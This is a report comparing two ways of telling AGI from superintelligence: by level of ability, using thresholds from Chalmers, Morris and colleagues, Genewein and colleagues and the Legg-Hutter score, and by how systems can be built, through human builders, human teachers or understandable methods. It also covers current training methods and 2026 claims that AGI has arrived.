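# AGI and Superintelligence: Telling Them Apart by Level of Ability or by How They Can Be Built

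## The two distinctions and the background they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as able as a human across most cognitive tasks, such as writing a report, planning a journey or diagnosing an illness. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or just superintelligence) is an AI system far more able than humans across nearly all domains. Both terms imply breadth as well as skill. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not a superintelligence because it can play only Go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes it for this reason.

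Authors differ on which humans to measure AI against. Genewein and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind compare AGI with the median person and superintelligence with large groups of experts. The comparison is rarely neat, because AI systems and people are good at different things. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to beginners, predicts that AI will be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at all of them.

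The usual way to separate AGI from superintelligence, which this report calls the level account, is only by how able they are compared with humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a typical version in a box for newcomers, which lists narrow AI (systems with a single function), AGI and superintelligence as "three levels of capability". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and then criticises the picture behind such lists, in which intelligence runs along a single line with humans as the benchmark.

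The construction account distinguishes AGI from superintelligence by how each can be built. Humans can build AGI by methods they understand, but building a superintelligence requires capability beyond the human level, either in the builders or in what the system learns from. Someone who holds this view can agree that a superintelligence would outperform every human, but would deny that this is what makes it a different kind of thing from AGI.

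Writers often mix the two distinctions. The newcomers' box that defines superintelligence by level adds that it could emerge if AGI undergoes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. This addition is about how superintelligence could be built, and the definition by level does not depend on it.

### Two systems with the same abilities

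An imaginary case shows how the two questions differ. Suppose that two AI systems do equally well on every task, from proving a theorem to drafting a treaty. A team of human engineers built the first. They used more data and bigger computers than anyone before them, but human researchers had already worked out every step of the method. The second was created by AI systems that do research on AI, and its design rests on work that no human could have done.

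On the level account, if one of the two systems is a superintelligence, so is the other, regardless of where they came from. On the construction account, the classification depends on their origin. The human-made system shows what people can build by methods they understand, so it counts as AGI however impressive it is. Only the AI-designed system might count as a superintelligence.

The "might" is needed because people built one of the two systems, so they had some route to that level of ability, even if they could never have followed the route that led to its twin. A defender of the construction account therefore has to decide whether to classify a system by its actual history or by whether any human route to the same abilities exists. Under the second criterion, both systems are AGI.

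Conversely, the same method might produce systems at different levels of ability. Suppose one team runs a well-understood recipe twice, first on a modest computer and then on an enormous one. The small run yields a system about as able as the median person, and the large run yields one that beats any group of experts at nearly everything. The level account puts these systems in different classes, but the construction account puts them in the same class because the same people made both in the same way. Nobody knows whether a recipe can be scaled that far, but Genewein and colleagues list scaling up AGI as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with new paradigms in AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement.

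So the two accounts can, in principle, classify the same system differently. Whether they do in practice depends on how capable a system known methods can produce. If those methods can't take systems much beyond human level, then humans could not have built any system well above that level on their own, and both accounts will draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in the same place.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher like those in the example, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the target date as March 2028. OpenAI says it has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating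 its own work* (2026) reports that the company's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day a human researcher works.

That figure measures the quantity of work, but the example needs an hour of work that no person could have done, not three days of work that a person could have. Not every leading company had reached the point of replacing its own staff, either. In the July 2026 system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

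### How developers make a current model

The construction account refers to methods humans understand and to what a system learns from. To judge either phrase, readers need to know roughly how developers make AI models today.

A current model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, but they do not write the weights by hand. When the network makes a mistake in training, the procedure adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that the features a network uses to recognise a face or continue a poem emerge from this training, and that the inner workings of the finished models remain poorly understood. A "known recipe"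 is therefore a procedure that people know, even if they cannot explain how the resulting model works.

The adjustments follow a training signal, which is information about which outputs are better. Developers use several signals, in stages.

The longest stage is pretraining. For a language model, developers gather a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and train the network to predict each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) from the words before it. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01, and zero if it was certain and correct. Training reduces the total penalty over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

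In this training, a model is scored on how closely its predictions match human text, including the errors in it. If a thousand web pages repeat a mistaken proof, a model that predicts the mistake scores better than one that predicts the correction. A model can still learn more than any one writer knows, because predicting everyone's text takes some grasp of law, chemistry, Portuguese and many other subjects. But the penalty doesn't reward an answer for being better than the one in the text.

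Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers refine it in post-training, mainly with two methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, is more learning from examples, on smaller and more carefully chosen sets. The second is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, often several for the same request, and each output is scored. The training procedure then changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model doesn't have to see a correct answer first, as long as it sometimes produces one, by whatever means.

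The source of the score then matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people's preferences. Anthropic, for instance, engages workers through outside platforms to choose between model outputs, among other tasks. Usually a second network learns to predict those choices and scores outputs in place of people, who could never read the millions of outputs that training requires. An output therefore scores well if people prefer it or the network predicts that they would.

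In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a test. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. An important difference between tests and judges is that a person can often write a test for a task they could not do themselves. For example, anyone with a calculator program can multiply two large prime numbers and check the product against a given number, but finding the two primes from the product alone may be beyond any living mathematician.

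AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, illustrates the difference. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by continually interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

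Silver and Sutton, both known for their work on reinforcement learning, argue from cases like this that a system learning from human judges cannot discover a strategy the judges fail to appreciate. In their view, a reward that comes from consequences in the world has no such limit. Their argument is one reason the construction account includes the source of the training signal.

Real models don't fit this outline exactly. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on public web text and other datasets, but also on synthetic data that other models generated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in pretraining. The extra computation goes into what developers call reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps,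 sometimes at great length, before it answers. Reinforcement learning improves these steps by rewarding those that end in a correct result. Progress has been greatest in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where a checker can verify the steps.

### A milestone or the end of the road

The choice between the accounts matters because it determines what human level is. It may be a level that developers will pass by doing more of what they already do, or it may be the most that humans can build by themselves. In the second case, going further requires either something better than any person at building AI, or lessons that no person could give.

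If AGI and superintelligence can be built in the same way, the change from one to the other could happen without any visible change of method. A company would gather more computers, improve its algorithms a little and train again, until its systems were far above human level. Genewein and colleagues take roughly this view, placing AGI and superintelligence on a continuum. They estimate that effective computing power (the hardware available, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves about 1.5 times, investment grows about 2.5 times and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to a little over 11. They think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count as well as single ones. They don't claim to know when progress will slow, or at what level of ability.

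If methods that rely on people can't produce superintelligence, building it will take a different kind of method, and outsiders could in principle watch for that change. They would look for AI systems that had taken over the design of their successors, or for training that no longer relied on human examples and human judges. The system that makes this change possible need not be an AGI. AISafety.info defines "seed AI" as any AI skilled enough at AI programming to start a self-improvement process that could lead to superintelligence, and says it might lack general ability at the start.

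The essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* gives one reason to expect progress to become harder near human level. ("LLM" is short for large language model, and "foom" is slang for a sudden runaway gain in intelligence.) The essay argues that a very capable model trained on a huge amount of human text will simulate human writing extremely accurately, but not superhuman writing, because the training text contains none. Developers can try to change this, but according to the essay, the attempt will probably be slow and bring only small gains as models grow. The argument is mainly about pretraining, so its strength depends on how much later training stages can add.

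Someone can accept that argument without placing the difficulty exactly at human level. A commenter on *the three ai pills*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, agrees that creating training data beyond what humans have already produced would be laborious, and that the slowdown would get worse as intelligence rises. But the commenter expects the slowdown to become severe only far above human level, at something one might loosely call an IQ of 1000. The commenter thinks that moving from a nation of geniuses with IQs around 150 to one with IQs around 200 might need little more than better network designs, and leaves open whether the result should be called ASI or "just AGI++".

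## Separating them by level of ability

The commenter who could not decide whether to call a nation of geniuses "ASI" or "just AGI++" was unsure where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. Writers who separate AGI from superintelligence by ability have proposed many thresholds. They disagree about whom to compare the machine with, which tasks to compare them on, and how much better the machine must be.

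### Where authors put the thresholds

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from science to dealing with people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as any intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of humans in nearly every field of interest. These definitions are easy to understand but hard to apply, because neither Good nor Bostrom gave a measure for "far", "much" or "greatly".

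In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would be AI+ but still far short of superintelligence. Chalmers also argues that each level leads to the next, but the definitions don't depend on that.

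*Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ladder with a grid. One side is generality, either narrow or general, and the other is performance, mostly expressed in percentiles. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system reaches the 90th, an Exceptional system the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms all humans. "Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with that of people fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but exclude physical work.

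On this grid, ASI means systems that are both general and Superhuman. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than leading scientists can, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI fits most earlier definitions of AGI. But they place the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

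Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, but they require much more of ASI. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps ten or more times. At ten times the speed, an ASI would have one year to beat what 20,000 experts produce in ten years, which is 200,000 person-years of work.

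Two other definitions refer to groups. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves "superintelligence" for AI that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with in any practically important domain. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full" AGI as matching or exceeding top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as exceeding the collective expertise of humanity.

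| Source | AGI, or the nearest equivalent | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | At least as intelligent as an average human | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |
| Morris and colleagues | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Better than every human on most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human on most cognitive tasks | Better and faster than tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually all tasks |
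| *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* | Usually avoids the term | Individuals and real-world groups cannot compete in any practically important domain |
| *What are AGI and superintelligence?* | Top human expert or better on essentially all cognitive tasks | Better than collective human expertise across all domains |

Writers who separate AGI from superintelligence by level of ability can still classify the same system differently. A system might narrowly beat the best individual at every cognitive task but lose to a good research institute. Morris and colleagues would call it ASI, Chalmers would call it AI+, Aguirre would call it full AGI, and Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI.

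### A score for intelligence in general

Percentiles depend on people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a measure that did not, and defined one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

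Here π (pi) is the agent, which is anything that chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, slightly adapted, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. A right guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its value is 0.5. If the coins are heavily biased, that agent does badly, and one that notices the bias does better.

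K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 0.001, and one that takes 20 bits has about 0.000001. The weights have to be unequal because infinitely many environments can't all be given the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

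An agent needs breadth to score well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has a very high value in one fairly complex environment and low values elsewhere, so its total is tiny. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it gains a little in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, achieves the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the far end of the scale on which AGI and ASI lie.

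The weighted total doesn't show how an agent's performance varies across environments. For example, if there are only three environments, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, agent A might achieve values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while agent B achieves 0.6 in all three. Both agents have a total of 0.525.

- A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525.
- B scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.525.

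If a typical person achieves 0.5 in each environment, A is well above human level in one and well below it in two, while B is modestly above it in all of them. A and B have the same score, even though B resembles an AGI and A resembles a specialist.

It is also unclear whether the score should measure what a system already knows or how well it learns. A young child knows less than an adult but may learn faster, and Legg and Hutter point out that people disagree about which of the two is more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues make a related point that AIXI is a way of learning, so the fair comparison is with a network design and its training procedure. A finished model has already done most of its learning, so AIXI would need the same training data before the two could be compared.

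### Why ability became the usual test

Researchers had practical reasons to define AGI and superintelligence by what a system can do. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and made "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles. Scientists have no agreed way to test whether a machine is conscious or truly understands, but they can test whether it writes a working program. For the sake of argument, Chalmers also measures intelligence only by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

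A test of ability also works on a system whose origin is secret. An outside laboratory can test a company's model through the same interface customers use, without knowing what data the company used or who designed the network. In the Legg-Hutter formula, the actions an agent chooses are the only thing about it that affects its score.

The third attraction is that ability comes in degrees. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need exact thresholds, because AGI and ASI are far enough apart on their continuum. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss progress before a perfect self-driving car exists.

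In a footnote, Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner workings of models might one day make it possible to measure process as well as ability, and that such measures could matter to future definitions of AGI.

### Jagged ability

A system has jagged ability if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. All current models are like this, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be too.

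Jaggedness makes a system's level depend heavily on how many tasks it has to pass. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks, and it beats every human at eight but does worse than the median person at the other two. If "most tasks" means eight out of ten, the system is Superhuman on most tasks and therefore an ASI. If it means nine out of ten, the system isn't even a Competent AGI. A small change in the pass mark moves it from the top of the scale almost to the bottom, skipping the levels in between. Morris and colleagues decline to set the proportion, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

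Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued in a 2026 post that the term AGI has stopped being useful because AI's abilities are jagged. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the usual definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, it may meet some definitions long before others. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance, but from inside you can see that it covers a wide area.

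Defenders of the level account can reply that people are uneven too. Morris and colleagues note that no individual performs consistently across all possible tasks, and we still call people generally intelligent. This reply helps with the pass mark but raises another difficulty. Nobody is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in all of contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese translation, let alone in most cognitive tasks. A system at the Expert level would therefore already be superhuman in breadth, two levels below the grid's Superhuman level. Aguirre accepts this about his own "full" AGI, which he says no human has and which resembles a large group of top experts combined.

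Another response is to publish the whole profile instead of a single level. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers list a model's mixture of levels in its documentation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, breaks human cognition down into the abilities that an AGI should match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that "narrow" and "general" are too few categories and propose five levels of generality. A profile gives a user much more information than a label does, but it can't be used to decide where AGI ends and superintelligence begins unless someone also decides which parts of the profile count.

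Jaggedness is less of a problem at the upper threshold, because a system far above humans at virtually everything has, by definition, hardly any weak spots. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that computers did not reach human-level chess on an exact day, but had clearly passed that level by the time they could crush the world champion. Jaggedness is still a problem if the weak spots never disappear. A system could outdo every research institute in physics, medicine and engineering but remain poor at a fifth of ordinary cognitive tasks. It would not be a superintelligence under most of the definitions in the table, however much it changed the world.

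### One mind against many

Chalmers compares machines with individual people, as do Morris and colleagues. But if superintelligence means being better than any individual, many organisations of ordinary people already qualify, at least on some tasks, since no single person could design an airliner or run a large hospital.

The machine's side of the comparison has the same problem. Developers can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as their computers allow. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AGI, each about as able as the median person. The copies could review a million contracts in the time a person needs for one, but they might do no better than a single copy at finding the key idea for a difficult proof if that idea is beyond all of them. Whether the million copies count as a superintelligence depends on whether they are one system and which task matters more.

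Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Yampolskiy (2020) summarises in *Human ≠ AGI*. Speed superintelligence is like a faster human, collective superintelligence is like a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans can't. Chalmers excludes mere speed because he assumes that running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their threshold.

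The comparison between a person and a group also depends on how much time each has. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses the retail chain Target as an example. Working for a large company doesn't make an employee any faster at stopping someone from stealing chewing gum. The company was probably much smarter than any individual about the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, but working those out may have taken months or years. A machine that outperforms the company over an afternoon might therefore still lose to it over a year.

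Genewein and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by setting a high threshold. In their definition, a single ASI can consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is compared with the best that a large, well-coordinated group of humans could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. This is fairer than comparing a million copies with one person. However, a single mind clearly beyond any human genius would not qualify if an entire research field could still outproduce it.

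### A human baseline that rises

A threshold based on human performance rises when people get better tools. Suppose a model translates better than 90% of professional translators, which makes it Expert at translation. The translators then start to use the model and correct its mistakes. Their work improves until the model on its own beats only half of them, so its level drops from Expert to Competent even though the model hasn't changed.

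Genewein and colleagues point out that if human experts could use any technology they were able to build, no machine could ever outperform them, because they could first build an ASI and then use it to do the task. Their definition therefore gives the experts only the technology and culture of 2010. They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They rejected it because it might be much harder to meet, and because it makes it easy to overlook that humans would still have to direct an ASI towards results they find worthwhile.

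The best baseline depends on the purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of judging whether self-driving cars are safe enough. A city making that decision would learn little from comparing the cars with drivers who have no modern safety equipment, since the cars would not replace those drivers. Someone who wants to follow AI over decades needs a baseline that doesn't change, such as one tied to a fixed date.

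However, a fixed date makes the test impossible to carry out in full, because nobody can gather twenty thousand experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years. Researchers can instead look at problems on which whole fields had already worked for a long time. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements, including an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which mathematicians had studied for generations. The proof shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Results like this suggest that AI can outperform a research field on some problems, but the definition requires it to do so on virtually all tasks.

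### Measuring how far above

Some thresholds require only that a machine does better than people, while others require that it does better by a certain distance. Thresholds of the second kind depend on the scale used to measure ability. Chalmers asks for a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and the most intelligent human scores 10. The gap is 9 points, so a superintelligence needs 19. If distance is measured by ratio instead, the human scores ten times as much as the mouse, so a superintelligence needs 100. If the scores are squared and then subtracted, the mouse has 1 and the human has 100, so a superintelligence needs 199, or about 14 on the original test.

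All three scales rank every system in the same order, and the test results don't show which scale is right. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and acknowledges that others might deny this.

The values of the Legg-Hutter score, which seems to supply such a measure, depend on the weights. K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, varies with the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They show that changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and argue that this number is small for any reasonable choice. Small changes can still matter. If the simplest of the three environments in the earlier example became two bits more complex and the most complex became two bits simpler, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Agent B would still score 0.525, but agent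 A, which had tied with it, would fall to 0.2625, half of B's score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weighting. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to apply because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, but to make sense of the idea of ever broader ability.

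Percentiles avoid the problem of scale, because squaring everyone's scores leaves the ranking unchanged. But they stop at 100%, so a system that barely beats the best human and one that beats them by an enormous margin are both classed as Superhuman. Genewein and colleagues avoid this limit by defining their threshold in numbers of people and years. The threshold is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on the units of a test, because twenty thousand experts are twice as many as ten thousand on any scale of intelligence.

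### Whether humans are general

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, disputes the lower end of the scale. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and argues that humans fail this test. His example comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random order, the brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well. The visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

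Yampolskiy also quotes examples from the AI researcher François Chollet. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also cannot handle spaces of four or more dimensions, or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

Yampolskiy concludes from this that an AGI, if it is truly general, could do everything a superintelligence can. The two would then be the same thing, and level of ability could not distinguish them.

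The examples are good evidence that human intelligence is specialised. They don't remove the gap between matching humans and far exceeding them, because Yampolskiy keeps a separate term, "human-level AI", for what most authors call AGI. He draws the line between human-level AI and AGI, while others draw it between AGI and superintelligence. He also claims that the definitions alone determine how fast AI will move beyond human level, but they can't determine how long developers need to get from one kind of system to another.

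The objection does show that the choice of tasks matters. Yampolskiy argues that an agent combining the AI programs of 2020 would have outperformed any individual human on average across all possible problems, although perhaps not humanity as a whole. Few people would have called it an AGI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current or future human interest.

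Tasks that no human can do need separate treatment. Morris and colleagues expect that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. On a task where every human scores zero, a system that barely works already outperforms 100% of humans. Such abilities make a system broader, but its percentile among humans doesn't measure how good it is at them.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

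Informed people looking at the same models don't agree on whether one of them is an AGI, which is a sign that the thresholds don't work well. Toner points to serious claims in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI already existed, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Big Technology* podcast in December 2025 that we had more or less passed AGI without the world changing much. He suggested moving on to superintelligence and defining it as a system that would do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a large laboratory than any person, even one assisted by AI. Under his definition, the human baseline rises as technology improves, whereas Genewein and colleagues fix it at 2010.

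In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reported that, in the same month, Google DeepMind described AGI as close, which implies that it had not arrived.

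Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was still two to three years away. He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The median human and nearly every physicist would fail it. His co-founder Shane Legg helped to write three of the main definitions, in the Legg-Hutter score, the Levels of AGI paper and *From AGI to ASI*, but still found it useful to qualify the term, and uses the more modest "Minimal AGI".

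AGI Society compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, and notes that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

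These figures cannot be used to place Astra on the grid of Morris and colleagues. Most are percentages of questions answered, not percentiles of skilled adults, and Morris and colleagues have never published the set of tasks that a general system must pass. The ARC-AGI-3 result also shows that a model's level can depend on the software around it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doubts the argument that current models are intelligent enough and lack only the right software to act as agents. He adds that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI.

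AGI Society also argues that what several systems achieve together is not evidence about any one of them, which matters when comparing one mind with many. For example, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

Part of the dispute disappears once people state their definitions. *AGI is Here* contrasts AGI with narrow AI, and by that standard chatbots qualified years ago. Todd considers defining AGI as AI that employers would rather hire than a person for almost any job, and finds that AI clearly hasn't met that standard. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen in advance. They would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.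 Their list can be criticised, but it sets a pass mark, which the Levels of AGI paper doesn't. A precise test may still measure things other than ability. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, a figure that can be checked but depends on prices and marketing as well as ability.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* is more sceptical. It argues that if AGI were a momentous threshold, it should be obvious when someone had crossed it. According to the essay, neither the capabilities of AI systems nor their effects change suddenly, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. This fits the continuum Genewein and colleagues describe and counts against treating any single point on it as an event, but it doesn't show that the ends of the continuum are alike.

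Toner still recommends "superintelligence" as a rough name for AI far beyond today's, because current systems remain well outside the range of what the term covers. A reader replied under her post that weird and misleading definitions of ASI were already appearing.

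## Separating them by how they can be built

The definitions by level all leave open how a machine gained its abilities. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's remark that his definition is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented".

The construction account calls a generally able system a superintelligence if every way of making it requires some ability that people lack, and an AGI otherwise. This definition doesn't specify who or what would need that ability. It might be the researchers who design the system, the source of the lessons it learns from, or anyone who wants to understand the method. Different writers have made claims of each sort, and the three resulting versions can classify the same system differently.

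### Builders, teachers and methods

The builder version defines superintelligence as what only more-than-human researchers could produce. A clear example would be a system that a group of AIs doing research trains on ordinary human text, using a network design that no human team would ever have found. The system would count as superintelligence because people could not have supplied its design, even though they supplied the text it learned from.

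In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) comes close to this view when he remarks that we don't tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence, though he is describing an expectation rather than proposing a definition. A reader on LessWrong objected that humans directly built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and called it a superintelligence for the world of board games. The reader's main guess was that humans could also directly build one for the real world, by writing the learning algorithm and letting training produce the weights.

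*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes I. J. Good's argument that a machine far surpassing people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good is sometimes read as a forerunner of the builder version, but his argument allows people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and requires a more-than-human designer only for its successors.

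On the teacher version, a system is a superintelligence if it has abilities that no system could gain by learning from human examples and human judgement. A clear case would be a general system that gained such abilities by learning as AlphaZero did, from the results of its own attempts. If human engineers had written all of its training code, it would be a superintelligence on the teacher version and an AGI on the builder version.

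One LessWrong post argues that teaching AI everything people know might be enough for AGI, whereas superintelligence requires learning things people don't know. To learn those things, a system has to explore by trying strategies that human data doesn't contain, and it needs feedback from the outcomes. Silver and Sutton's argument about human judges is similar, but they offer it as a reason to change how AI learns, not as a definition of superintelligence.

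The understanding version defines superintelligence as AI that cannot be produced by any method humans understand. Suppose AI researchers give a company a training procedure, and its engineers follow it on their own computers. They get a superintelligence, but nobody can work out why the procedure works. How often this would happen depends on what counts as understanding a method, since nobody can fully explain today's models either.

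The understanding version requires a method that people could not understand even after seeing it. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that nobody knows the method yet. A LessWrong commenter, for example, expects superintelligence to come from some way of learning deep skills quickly, and says that nobody currently knows how to do that. People may find such a method easy to understand once someone discovers it.

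Finding a method and following it are different achievements, as with mathematical proofs. If AI systems doing research discovered a method that no human would have thought of, they might still explain it well enough for graduate students to use. The understanding version would class the resulting system as an AGI, while the builder version would class it as a superintelligence if "produce" includes discovering the method. If "produce" means only carrying out the method, the students have produced the system themselves, so the builder version would not class it as a superintelligence.

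### Definitions based on no longer needing people

Several people have proposed other definitions, most of which depend on whether AI still needs humans for something. These definitions are not based purely on level of ability or purely on how AI can be built.

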